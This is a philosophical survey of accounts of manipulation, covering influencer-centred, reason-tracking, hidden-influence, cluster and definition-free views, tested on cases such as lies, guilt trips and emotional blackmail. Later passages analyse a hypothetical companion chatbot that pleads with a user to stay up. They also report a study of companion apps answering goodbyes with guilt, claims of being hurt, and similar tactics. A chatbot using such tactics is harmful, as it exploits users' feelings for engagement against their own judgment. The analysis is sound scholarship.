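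De Marco and Davies (2026), in *Manipulation*, announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen in the Journal of Practical Ethics. Noggle's and Cohen's articles are due in September 2026, and comments from four other philosophers are due in March 2027.

### Whose standards count

If manipulation means leading people astray, the account needs a standard for what counts as astray. Noggle considered objective standards, the target's standards and the influencer's, and in 1996 chose the influencer's. On this view, Irving manipulates Tonya with guilt only if he tries to make her feel guiltier than he thinks she should.

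There were three reasons for this choice. First, reasonable people disagree about how much guilt or anger a situation calls for, and there may be no objective answer. Second, it makes manipulation depend on what the influencer believes, just as lying depends on what the speaker believes. Third, influencers can at least know whether they are manipulating someone, which matters if we want to tell them not to do it.

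It also has some odd results, which Noggle accepts. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fear is appropriate, though what he does may be even worse than manipulation. A child who sulks while honestly believing that everyone ought to be paying attention isn't manipulating anyone either.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, takes this to an extreme with Egon, a character who values only the satisfaction of his own desires and is convinced that other people are in their ideal state when they are serving him. He deceives them and plays on their emotions as it suits him. But on this account he never manipulates anyone, because he never moves anyone away from what he thinks is ideal for them. This seems backward, since it makes an influencer harder to call manipulative the more self-centered he is.

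Werner also finds cases in which the test classifies innocent behavior as manipulation. A racist school principal believes it would be best for a certain student to stay uneducated and afraid of him. One day, out of professional habit, he treats her with respect and helps her learn. By his own standards he is leading her astray, so under the test his decent treatment of her counts as manipulation.

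Jason Hanna prefers objective standards, which would deal with the cases of both Egon and the principal. But under those standards, you could also be manipulating a friend by encouraging an attitude that you both sincerely thought was right, perhaps after long reflection, if it turned out to be wrong. Werner finds that hard to accept, and it is an odd thing to call manipulation.

In 2018 Noggle suggested using the influencer's standards to judge whether a person was guilty of acting manipulatively, and objective standards to settle questions of policy. One such question is whether health professionals may use nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. Werner objects that this leaves "manipulation" with two meanings and no systematic connection between them.

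That is a fair criticism of a definition, but Noggle's division seems sensible in practice. Before blaming Irving, we need to know what he thought he was doing. But when a regulator is deciding whether to allow a sales technique, its effect on customers matters much more than its designer's sincerity. A similar choice arises for the two-route account, since Rudinow requires only a "supposed" weakness.

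### Influence that doesn't track reasons

Noggle suggests in his 2025 book that the mistake account could also be put in terms of tracking reasons. Gorin had already defined manipulation in 2018 as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An influence tracks reasons if it moves people only when there is good reason for them to be moved. For example, a smoke alarm tracks reasons for leaving the building if it goes off only when there is a fire.

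Bill's assurance to Anne that his bike is in perfect shape doesn't track reasons, because he would have said it whatever condition the bike was in. Nagging doesn't track reasons either, because a teenager who begs for a phone every evening will wear a parent down about as well whether the phone is a good idea or a bad one. The definition covers both cases without mentioning false beliefs or weakness.

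The best case for this account is manipulation that uses good reasons. Claudia Mills argued in 1995 that manipulators disguise bad reasons as good ones and care only about whether a reason works. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, points out that these two claims conflict, because someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works better.

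Gorin describes a person who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, and telling you things you can easily check. Then they have to leave the country, and they never tell the lie. Gorin says they still manipulated you, and you would probably agree if you found the plan in their diary.

This is a difficult case for Noggle, because the advice and arguments improved your beliefs. It is easier for the two-route account, because you thought the person was straightforwardly honest and the plan depended on that belief. Gorin rightly says that you had good reason to trust them during those months, but you were still wrong about their intentions. It is also unclear how the tracking account should describe the case. Each piece of advice tracked reasons very well, but the campaign to win your trust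 did not, because it would have gone ahead whether or not the person deserved that trust.

Renzo's 2025 definition is more detailed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

Including cases where the target does the right thing for the wrong reason is useful, because the account then allows for manipulation that benefits the target. If Irving uses a guilt trip to keep Tonya from going back to her abusive partner, she does what she has most reason to do, but she does it to avoid letting Irving down, when she should do it because her partner is dangerous. Renzo can explain why it would have been better to help her see the danger. Gorin describes a similar case, in which a doctor words the likely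 outcomes of treatment so that a severely depressed patient makes the choice she would endorse when well. Gorin thinks that this is manipulation, though not wrong, and that Noggle's account excludes manipulation that leads people where the influencer thinks they should go.

If manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons, we need to specify which reasons count, as one of Gorin's cases shows. Jacques has concluded, after long reflection, that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques is persuaded and kills himself. James's influence closely tracked the reasons that follow from Jacques's own beliefs, so by that standard it wasn't manipulation. It probably was manipulation if the standard is the reasons Jacques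 really had, but then we have to decide what makes life worth living before we can classify what James did.

Emotional blackmail is a more ordinary form of the problem and may be the hardest case for these accounts. Once Irving has threatened to end the friendship, Tonya has a reason to do X, and the threat moves her because of that reason. Excluding reasons that the influencer created to get his way would also exclude ordinary offers, such as Mudit's offer to pay Frank for washing his car. A defender of the tracking account would therefore have to say which created reasons are legitimate, which is very close to saying which kinds of pressure are manipulative.

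### Not caring whether the target sees the reasons

Klenk thinks manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the target. He thinks this lack of care is what matters, and that Noggle is wrong to focus on what manipulators want to do to their targets. A method reveals reasons if it helps people do what their reasons support, and do it because they recognize those reasons. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this as well as arguments, because they can also help someone see what matters.

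Klenk calls this negligence, even in a schemer like Iago. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, grants that Iago was clever and deliberate, but says he was utterly negligent about Othello's reasons because he cared only about whether his plan succeeded. Klenk compares manipulation with what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

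The comparison is awkward for an account that also has to cover lying. The condition of the bike gives Anne an excellent reason not to pay a hundred dollars, and Bill is trying to hide that reason from her, so he isn't indifferent to her reasons. The definition still covers him, because someone who hides a reason isn't trying to reveal it, but "doesn't care" understates what he did.

Klenk's account does better with pressure. People often sulk because it gets them their way, without a plan or any opinion about how guilty their partner ought to feel. To call this manipulation, Noggle has to find an intention to lead the partner astray, while Klenk only has to find that the sulker isn't trying to help the partner see reasons. Manipulation can therefore be unintentional on Klenk's account, which makes it attractive to people thinking about machines.

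Klenk also uses the example of a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. Noggle has argued that such nudges can be manipulative because they don't draw attention to relevant facts. Klenk replies that the manager wants the pupils to eat salad, and that any bad reasoning behind their choice is a side effect. So if the manager is manipulating the pupils, as Klenk thinks, it can't be because he intends them to make a mistake.

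Klenk tries to make this exact with two conditions, and counts an influencer who violates either one as a manipulator. The first is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons. The second is that the chosen method would in fact reveal them. Taken literally, these conditions count some people as manipulators who aren't. A teacher who tries hard to explain something but only confuses the class violates both, because the explanation revealed no reasons and the teacher used it anyway, yet the teacher hasn't manipulated anybody. The informal version gets this case right because it depends on why the teacher chose the method.

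Mark's threat to hurt himself is a further problem. Klenk separates coercers from manipulators by saying that a coercer relies on giving the victim a good reason to comply. Mark relies on this too, so by this criterion one of Klenk's own examples of manipulation looks more like coercion.

These accounts have the most trouble with harmless influence. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the example of smiling at a clerk, which people do partly to get better service. Cohen uses it against definitions of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but it also counts against Klenk's account, since hardly anyone smiles at a clerk to reveal reasons.

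Klenk accepts that the definition is broad. On this view, lovers manipulate each other and parents manipulate small children, often legitimately, and manipulation is wrong only when the situation calls for persuasion. The view is consistent, but the definition is nearly as broad as Faden, Beauchamp and King's, and it is of little use to an assessor trying to tell a guilt trip from ordinary friendliness. Rudinow's definition is narrower, because a tendency to be a little nicer to friendly customers is not much of a weakness.

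### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The target isn't aware of the influence and, in a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "couldn't easily become aware of" it. Lies fit this definition well, since Bill's lie would have been useless if Anne had recognized it. The definition extends to the weakness route through cognitive biases, which mostly operate without people noticing.

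One of Gorin's cases shows the appeal of the idea. Ms. Jackson is ninety and very ill, and she insists on an expensive treatment for a condition that isn't threatening her life. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it, but doesn't want to upset her by saying so. He tells her that 10 percent of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do, and she decides it's too risky. The figure is true, and she could easily have worked out the survival rate from it. But she doesn't notice how the wording affects her, so she can't correct for it. Many philosophers think autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them, and people can't reflect on an influence they haven't noticed.

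Open tactics, such as nagging and the guilt trip in Cohen's example of the mother and daughter, are the obvious difficulty. Werner notes that Susser and colleagues would classify open influence as either coercion or persuasion, perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. Nagging doesn't look like either, because a teenager who asks for a phone for the fortieth time isn't offering a new reason, and the parent can still say no. Stretching "coercion" to cover such cases would also reintroduce the problem of the unfaithful husband who says that an open seduction coerced him.

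Other versions require something else to be hidden. Gregory Whitfield's 2020 version requires only that the influencer's methods make their intentions deniable. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it isn't obvious that peer pressure or nagging works only when the person doing it could plausibly deny what they want.

Alan Ware proposed in 1981 that the target must lack knowledge or understanding of how the influence works. This account handles guilt trips better. The daughter may see clearly what her mother is doing without realizing how much of her guilt comes from the tone of voice. But most people have only a vague idea of how anything influences them, including a good argument, so Ware's version could cover nearly all influence.

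Some hidden influence is also innocent. A teacher may put the easiest question first in a test so that nervous pupils don't give up. The pupils are unlikely to notice, and few people would call it manipulation. So being hidden seems neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. It is still a useful warning sign, because it is reasonable to suspect a tactic that would stop working if someone explained it.

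### One lie and one guilt trip

The accounts are easiest to compare on the same two cases, Bill's lie about the bike and the mother's guilt trip over her daughter's trivial decision.

| Account | Bill's lie | The mother's guilt trip |
|---|---|---|
| Two-route account | Manipulation: it gives Anne a false belief | Manipulation: it plays on something that makes her mother hard to refuse |
| Noggle | Manipulation: Anne's mistake is a false belief | Manipulation: the daughter's mistake is undeserved guilt, or giving in against her own judgment |
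| Gorin and Renzo | Manipulation: Anne buys without responding to the bike's real condition | Manipulation: guilt moves the daughter whether or not her plan is a bad one |
| Klenk | Manipulation: Bill chose his words to sell the bike | Manipulation: the mother chose her reproach because it works |
| Hidden influence | Manipulation: Anne doesn't know that Bill is lying | Not manipulation: the daughter sees what her mother is doing |

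All the accounts give the same verdict on Bill, and only the hidden-influence account gives a different verdict on the mother. Replacing the two-route account with Noggle's, Gorin's, Renzo's or Klenk's would therefore change the explanation of why these cases are or aren't manipulation, but not the verdicts themselves.

The verdicts can differ, though, if the mother sincerely believes that her daughter is behaving terribly and ought to feel guilty. By Noggle's 1996 standard, the mother is then not manipulating her daughter, because she is trying to produce the guilt she thinks her daughter should feel. Klenk could agree if the mother chose the reproach to make her daughter see what she owes her family. By objective standards it is still manipulation, because the decision is trivial and doesn't deserve much guilt. It is also still manipulation on the two-route account if the mother is relying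 on her daughter's inability to refuse her.

Or suppose the daughter feels no guilt. She sees that her mother will keep reproaching her for a week, and she reasonably decides that her plan isn't worth it. She hasn't acted against her own judgment and none of her beliefs or emotions is faulty, so Noggle can't find a mistake. The case is difficult for Rudinow too, because it is hard to say what weakness her mother has exploited.

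## Accounts that do without a definition

Philosophers usually respond to a hard case, such as the daughter who calmly gives in to her mother, by revising one of the definitions. Felicia Ackerman suggested in 1995 that the revisions will never end, because the concept of manipulation has no definition.

### No feature is necessary or sufficient

Ackerman listed features that people associate with manipulation, such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness, and playing on non-rational impulses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ackerman argued that no single feature is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative. Each is relevant to whether the word applies, but there is no exact rule about which combinations are enough. Ackerman called this "combinatorial vagueness", a term that Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, trace to the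 philosopher William Alston.

Rudinow's definition already allows that neither deception nor playing on a weakness is necessary for manipulation, since it joins them with "or". But it makes each of them sufficient, and Ackerman denies this. The grumpy man who lies to a passerby to avoid a conversation is some evidence that deception isn't sufficient. A mugger who picks a victim he knows to be timid is playing on a weakness, but most people would call that coercion rather than manipulation.

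The two-route account also fails if some manipulation neither deceives nor exploits a weakness, and Cohen describes two cases that might fit. In one, Gabby doesn't mind whether she gets option A or option D, but D would benefit Daphne a great deal. Daphne starts by giving Gabby sensible reasons for B rather than arguing for D. She waits until C seems a small step from B, gives reasons for C, and then moves Gabby from C to D in the same way. Gabby has good reasons at every step and never learns that Daphne had a plan.

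Cohen uses the case against Noggle because Gabby makes no mistake. It also seems to count against Rudinow, because Daphne tells no lies and getting used to things gradually is hardly a weakness. A defender could reply that Gabby wrongly thinks Daphne is just advising her on one decision at a time, and that the plan depends on this mistake.

That reply doesn't work for Cohen's other case. A beggar watches a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, and then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity, but he wouldn't have stopped in the street a minute earlier. Now he has his hand in his pocket, his children are watching, and he would be embarrassed to eat fancy chocolates in front of a man in need. He gives, acting on his own values. He has no relevant false belief, and wanting to set his children an example isn't a weakness, though his embarrassment might be.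 Some people will say the beggar only chose a good moment to ask. Cohen can accept that disagreement more easily than Rudinow can, because an account without sharp boundaries leads us to expect borderline cases.

Cohen also argues that we can't apply any definition without already having a sense of what manipulation is. Suppose Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would meet useful people there, privately hoping that she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen thinks this isn't manipulation, but that it would be if David approached Dina with the same advice, knowing that she is attracted to him. Gorin's definition, which Cohen is criticizing, doesn't mention who started the conversation.

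Cohen's example is weaker than it looks because it changes two things at once. In the second version, a different person speaks first, but David may also be playing on Dina's attraction to him, which can be identified under the two-route account without relying on intuition about the case. If the only change were who spoke first, it would be much less clear that David manipulates her.

### Operating a person like a machine

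Cohen's own account treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which has a set of criteria, none of them necessary. The more criteria a case meets, the closer it is to the typical examples. Philosophers object to Rudinow's "or" by asking why the things it joins belong together, and the same objection can be raised against Cohen's longer list.

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that we see some influence as operating a person like a machine, and calls this "mechanification". Argument and other kinds of influence are so mixed up in ordinary conversation that we can't identify manipulation by looking for whatever isn't argument. Instead, as the details of an act gradually change, at some point we start to see it as working someone's controls. For Cohen, the concept of manipulation applies because we see the act this way.

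The metaphor fits Iago, who knows exactly what will provoke Othello, better than it fits nagging. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times needs no insight into how a parent's mind works. Cohen could reply that nagging is a less typical case of manipulation.

Cohen lists ten criteria, and a made-up case shows how they work. A woman has told her companion chatbot that she hates letting people down. At midnight she says she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be lonely and begs her for ten more minutes. She stays for an hour, though she thinks she should sleep, and regrets it in the morning. The company behind the chatbot earns more when people stay longer.

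| Cohen's criterion | The pleading chatbot |
|---|---|
| Kind of intention | Unclear: the company wants longer sessions, but perhaps nobody chose pleading as the method |
| Intensity of intention | Unclear for the same reason |
| Getting into the target's head | Met: the plea fits what she has revealed about herself |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerability | Met: she finds it hard to disappoint anyone |
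| Bypassing or subverting rational control | Partly met: she can still think it over, but stays against her own judgment |
| Nontransparency | Partly met: the plea is open, but the company's interest in it isn't |
| Effect on the target | Met, though mildly: she loses sleep and regrets it |
| Influence for the influencer's own sake | Met: the company profits |
| Making the target a pawn in a grand plan | Barely met: the business plan covers all users and doesn't single her out |
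| Low expectation of influence | Partly met: she expects company from the app, and perhaps some coaxing, but not pressure to stay up |

This puts the plea well toward the manipulative end of the scale, though not as far along as Iago. But we can't just count the rows, because Cohen leaves it to perception which combinations amount to manipulation. Two people could fill in the table identically and still disagree about whether the plea is manipulative.

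The verdict is simpler under the two-route account. The plea works on something that makes it hard for her to leave, so it is manipulation if someone meant it to work that way. If she stays because she falsely believes the chatbot will be lonely, she may also have been deceived.

The two accounts give different results if we change her reasons for using the chatbot. Suppose she is on call overnight and has asked it to do whatever it takes to keep her awake. It sends the same plea, which works through the same reluctance to disappoint. Under the two-route account, this is still manipulation. On Cohen's scale, it ranks much lower than the original case because she expects the influence, wants its effect and benefits from it. It might still count as mild manipulation, since Cohen thinks that people who set their own alarm clocks ten minutes fast are manipulating themselves. But the much lower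 ranking seems right, and a yes-or-no account has no way to show that difference.

Deception and the exploitation of weakness still matter on this kind of account. Exploiting vulnerability is one of Cohen's ten criteria. Cohen doesn't list deception by name, although Ackerman does, but it can fall under nontransparency or subverted reasoning. An assessor can still usefully report that a chatbot misled a user or played on her loneliness, but can't conclude from either fact that the influence was manipulative, or from the absence of both that it was innocent.

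Treating manipulation as a cluster also complicates moral judgment. Jongepier and Klenk point out that if manipulative acts have no element in common, no single moral reason can count against all of them. Sulking to get your way and comforting a friend may both be manipulative, and we would have to judge them separately.

### Leaving the definition aside

Ackerman and Cohen think that a traditional definition of manipulation is impossible. Others doubt that we need one, whether or not it is possible.

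Barnhill, in *How philosophy might contribute to the practical ethics of online manipulation* (2022), considers an ad that Donald Trump's political team ran in the 2018 congressional elections. It showed Central American migrants heading for the US border alongside a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. On Noggle's 1996 account, the ad wasn't manipulative if its makers thought the fear it stirred up was appropriate. On an account that requires hidden influence, an ad that stoked racist fear openly wouldn't count as manipulative either. Barnhill argues that ethicists who discuss only what meets their definition of manipulation could end up ignoring ads like these because the people who complained had used the wrong word, and calls this "a kind of practical ethics malpractice".

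Barnhill also doubts that philosophers will ever agree on a definition, or that agreement would help much. Suppose a campaign sends voters only true information about the policies they already care about. Whether this is manipulative depends partly on how broadly informed a voter ought to be, and a definition of manipulation won't settle that.

Barnhill suggests instead that we find the feature that led someone to complain and ask whether it is a problem. Is the influence covert? Is it misleading, even if every statement is true? Does it play on a weakness, and is that weakness peculiar to this person or common to everyone? Does the situation call for reflection at all? For the pleading chatbot, we could ask, without using the word "manipulation", whether it is acceptable to use a customer's fear of disappointing people to keep her online.

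The existing definitions are still useful because they suggest what to ask. Barnhill's questions cover both of Rudinow's routes, deception and exploitation of weakness. But Barnhill also wants to examine effects on a whole system, which questions about one person influencing another can miss. For example, fake accounts can make a candidate look popular, which can win the candidate real support. The main harm may be to the election, even if each voter saw only a few posts.

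The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a similar approach to law in *Manipulation* (2025). He doubts that any single definition covers all manipulation, and offers two quite different ones meant only to capture important cases. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the proposal, an approximate definition is enough for this purpose if it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate.

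Two of Sunstein's test cases show why this might work. In one, a beach hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 in compulsory nightly fees. In the other, a father urges his adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising the child and adding that he may not live much longer. A legislature could protect the hotel's guests without deciding whether the father is manipulating anyone. But a right tailored to familiar tactics may not cover a new one.

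### Whether the wrong is something else

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that we can also explain why manipulation is wrong without defining it. On Gibert's "Reductive View", manipulation is wrong only when it infringes another of the target's rights, such as a right against being misled, and the manipulation itself is not an additional wrong.

Gibert's main evidence is a set of cases in which someone makes another person reason worse and apparently does nothing wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes several. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that he will pay more for a sweater afterward. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe so that he will take foolish risks. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his insecurity about his masculinity. Gibert says the negotiator owes the hostage taker no apology, which suggests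 there wasn't even a small wrong for the good result to outweigh.

Parmer replies that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is normally wrong. This seems right, so the missing apology proves little. The saleswoman and the basketball player are better evidence for Gibert, although Parmer says people do dispute the ethics of such tactics.

A harder question is which rights to include. In another of Gibert's examples, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of these rights and adds this one to handle an awkward case. We might also need to understand manipulation before we could say whether a right against it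 belongs on the list.

The objection is more serious for the weakness route. A right against being misled is familiar and would cover much of the deceptive route. It is much less clear what right the mother infringes when she uses guilt to change her daughter's trivial decision. A right not to have one's guilt exploited would cover this case, but it is very close to a right against manipulation, which Gibert wanted to avoid. Gibert could instead say that the mother does nothing wrong, but many people in the daughter's position would disagree.

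### Enforcing a rule without a sharp edge

Cohen's scale makes a rule against manipulation hard to enforce. If manipulation is a matter of degree, a company can't tell in advance whether its chatbot complies. Two judges could also disagree about the same plea, and Cohen's account offers no definition to settle which of them is right.

One reply is that many useful concepts lack exact boundaries. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, who points out that there are no exact conditions for being a mountain, but geologists still study mountains and climbers still climb them. This is a good defense of the concept, but a regulator who issues fines for manipulation has to decide whether borderline cases count.

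Speed limits are a better comparison. Driving gets more dangerous gradually, but legislators still set a limit. However, speed is a single quantity that police can measure, whereas Cohen's criteria are ten different things with no agreed way to combine them. Banning one specific kind of conduct would be more practical, such as companion apps answering a goodbye with an appeal to guilt. Such a rule would miss other kinds of manipulation. It would also stop the chatbot from pleading with the woman who asked it to keep her awake, unless the rule made an exception for users who request this.

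The two-route account is less precise than its yes-or-no verdicts make it seem. To classify the chatbot's plea as manipulation, someone first has to decide how hard an influence must be to resist before it counts as exploiting a weakness.

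## What counts as a weakness

Deciding how hard an influence must be to resist is only part of the job, because writers on manipulation use "weakness" for at least five different things:

- a lasting trait of one person, such as vanity or gullibility
- membership of a group whose members are easier to influence, such as young children
- a passing state, such as grief or fatigue
- a reasoning bias that nearly everyone has, such as finding a 10 percent death rate more alarming than a 90 percent survival rate
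- a good trait that someone can use against its owner, such as the loyalty that made John pay for Peter's dinner

Someone who plays on a lasting trait usually has to know something about the target. Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, imagines Dick Cheney getting George W. Bush to approve wiretapping and the invasion of Iraq by telling him that he is the kind of man who makes tough decisions. In this story Bush is insecure and needs to see himself as a tough guy, and the same words would do little to someone without that need. In another of Barnhill's examples, a seller bakes cookies before an open house, which requires no knowledge of any particular buyer.

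Treating whole groups as vulnerable is cruder than assessing individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people with little social or political power are easier to manipulate, and that people desperate for money or company find pressure harder to resist. One advantage of the list of vulnerabilities in the EU's AI law is that it can protect a group without anyone assessing each member, but it will also cover people who don't need protection. The encyclopedia also cites Sarah Skwire's criticism of a book in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call various sales practices manipulative. Skwire suspects that they do so because they can't otherwise explain customers' choices that seem irrational to them. If people are judged vulnerable because their choices seem irrational to someone else, the label can be used to overrule them.

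Passing states, such as tiredness, differ from other weaknesses because the influencer can often cause them. Michael Cholbi observes that resisting temptation wears people down, and they may come to intend something that doesn't reflect their considered values. That may be why a teenager's fortieth request for a phone works when the first one didn't. The woman who stays up at midnight because a chatbot pleads with her might easily have closed the app when she was less tired.

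### Contextual and supposed weaknesses

Good traits such as loyalty are the hardest to count as weaknesses, because it sounds wrong to call them that. Barnhill accounts for them with the term "contextual weakness". An ordinary weakness, for Barnhill, is a trait or disposition that tends to make people fall short of Noggle's ideals for belief, desire and emotion, in ways that are usually bad for them. A contextual weakness is a trait that normally isn't a weakness but is one in the present situation.

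Barnhill's example is another story about Bush, who went to Yale and feels a cold, controlled malice toward anyone from Princeton. The malice normally helps him compete. But Karl Rove, who is secretly working for the other side, knows that voters will dislike it if they see it in a debate, so he reminds Bush that his opponent went to Princeton.

An influencer can also create the context that turns a habit into a weakness. For example, a member of Congress might give a speech full of acronyms and obscure programs, then hold up a chart with a single red line pointing down and announce that the bill will wreck the economy. Looking for a simple way to make sense of a lot of information is usually sensible, but it becomes a liability when the speaker has supplied both the information and the simple story.

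Rudinow's word "supposed" makes the influencer's belief decisive, but it leaves unclear whether the influencer must suppose only that the target has a certain trait or also that the trait is a weakness. For example, a health official might put a photograph of a diseased lung on cigarette packets. If she thinks smokers are afraid of cancer and are right to be, she doesn't suppose that their fear is a weakness. She could use the same photograph while thinking that smokers are too squeamish to look at it and think straight, and then she would be supposing a weakness. Rudinow probably meant to require both beliefs, because he brought in weakness to explain why a target can't resist. Requiring both seems a reasonable way to judge the official, but it is no better suited to setting policy than Noggle's use of the influencer's standards.

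### Too narrow or too wide

If only lasting defects count as weaknesses, such as vanity or a neurotic tendency to feel guilty, then many ordinary guilt trips aren't manipulation. In one of Barnhill's cases, Mike wants his daughter Janice to cancel a trip to Brazil because he thinks she should save her money. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes somewhere so dangerous, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may have no defect. Barnhill says that guilt trips can work on low self-esteem or excessive guilt, but also on plain tender-heartedness, a trait most parents would welcome. Emotional blackmail raises the same problem, because it often works on people who simply care about someone. Adding grief, fatigue and reasoning biases to the list of weaknesses still doesn't cover these cases.

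Perhaps a weakness is any feature of people that lets an influence move them without giving them a new reason. This covers Janice, but it also covers a graphic warning about texting while driving, which works by frightening drivers and may tell them nothing new. It covers much moral persuasion too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that appealing to the Golden Rule often means asking the listener to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end. Greenspan remarks that we often endorse an element of manipulation in families and couples, as when we cheer up a friend. If all of these play on weaknesses, we learn very little from finding that an influence plays on one.

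The wide reading would also make every successful lie an exploitation of weakness, so deception would no longer be a separate route to manipulation. Bill's lie about the bike, for example, worked because Anne was willing to trust a seller, and willingness to trust is a good trait that someone can use against its owner. Barnhill, who ultimately defines manipulation in terms of weakness alone, doesn't count simple lies as manipulation and concedes that readers may find this exclusion ad hoc.

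### The friend who means it

Emotional blackmail is the best test of the word "weakness", because in its plainest form it involves no deception. Suppose Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship if she does Y. He means it, she believes him, and he doesn't exaggerate how upset he is. Since he hasn't deceived her, on the two-route account he manipulates her only if he is exploiting a weakness.

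Tonya isn't unusually needy, she belongs to no vulnerable group, and she has slept well. Assuming she doesn't overestimate how much she would miss Irving, she gives in because she cares about a friend. Her caring looks like a contextual weakness, since Irving is using a good trait against her. But Barnhill's definition also requires that it make her fall short of some ideal in a way that is likely to be bad for her. If giving in is sensible, as it was when she chose between the two films, she doesn't fall short of any ideal.

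Like Noggle, Barnhill separates manipulating a person from manipulating a situation, and admits to having no single account of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that Irving's threat belongs with the manipulation of situations. Irving seems to tamper with Tonya's mind at least as directly as Iago tampers with Othello's by leaving a handkerchief where it will arouse suspicion.

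Suppose Irving has a different purpose but Tonya is unchanged. She is about to take a job with a company whose business he thinks is cruel. He tells her that he doesn't believe he could stay friends with her if she took it, and he says this because she ought to know, not to stop her. She has the same trait, hears nearly the same words and faces the same loss, yet most people would call this a fair warning. The difference between a warning and blackmail must therefore have to do with how Irving is using the friendship, not with a weakness in Tonya. Greenspan has suggested that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. This fits the case well, because friends may leave each other but shouldn't offer their friendship in exchange for obedience.

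### Attempts to repair the definition

One repair is to say that an emotional appeal exploits a weakness only if the emotion doesn't fit the facts. Barnhill pairs the story of the Brazilian trip with one in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike spends the weekend telling her it was wrong and she should give it back. In both stories she feels very guilty and does what he wants, but so much guilt is warranted only in the embezzlement story, and Barnhill counts only the talk about Brazil as manipulation. The test allows graphic warnings for the same reason Noggle's account does.

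The test also explains some familiar disagreements. People dispute whether a sad film is manipulative because they disagree about how sad its events ought to make us. Barnhill found some of Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speeches manipulative because she thought they inspired more hope than their content justified. Many of her friends thought that much hope was entirely appropriate.

The emotion has to fit the decision as well as the facts. A widow's grief fits her loss, but it isn't a reason to buy a more expensive coffin, and an undertaker who uses it to sell her one is surely playing on a weakness. Likewise, the smell of Barnhill's cookies is a good reason to buy a cookie from a bakery but a bad reason to buy a house. With this addition, the repair handles most cases, but not Irving's, because Tonya's fear of losing him fits the facts and he has made sure it bears on her decision.

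Another repair is to define weakness by the method used. On this view, which borrows from the accounts based on tracking reasons, an appeal plays on a weakness only if it would have worked just as well with no good reason behind it. Mike's talk of being sick with fear might well have kept Janice from going to Belgium even without a good reason for her to stay. Irving's threat would move Tonya whether X was wise or foolish. Both meet this condition, which seems right. But ordinary offers, which already caused trouble for those accounts, would meet it too, unless we add that wanting money isn't a weakness, and then we still have to decide what a weakness is.

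Graphic warnings raise a further difficulty, because whether they exploit a weakness depends on how we describe their method. A gruesome photograph on a loaf of bread would put people off bread, although bread is harmless. If the method is showing people gruesome photographs, it works even when there is no good reason to avoid the product, so the picture on a cigarette packet exploits a weakness. If the method is showing people true photographs of what a product does, nobody could use it against bread, and the picture on the packet does not exploit a weakness. The more specific description seems fairer to a government that would never have printed the picture without evidence, but choosing it means looking at how the government decides what to print, as well as how the picture affects smokers.

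Asking about the target's own outlook works no better for Irving's threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Cave describes a kind of manipulation that engages unconscious motives instead of the things a person consciously cares about, though he doesn't claim that all manipulation is of this kind. Mandava and Millum ask whether the target would, on reflection, reject the desire that moved them. Tonya knows that she cares about Irving and would not reject that concern on reflection.

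A defender of the two-route account could say that Irving is pressuring Tonya without manipulating her, but nearly everyone would call this manipulation. The alternative is to restore pressure to the list of routes, where Rudinow first had it, and then explain why parking fines aren't manipulative. This seems better because, although the definition becomes longer, we don't have to call Tonya's affection for her friend a defect.

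### Saying goodbye to a companion app

The same uncertainty affects experiments on chatbots, because researchers seldom specify what kind of weakness they mean. De Freitas and colleagues sent 200 goodbyes to each companion app they tested, each after four exchanges of small talk. Excluding Flourish, the rate of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

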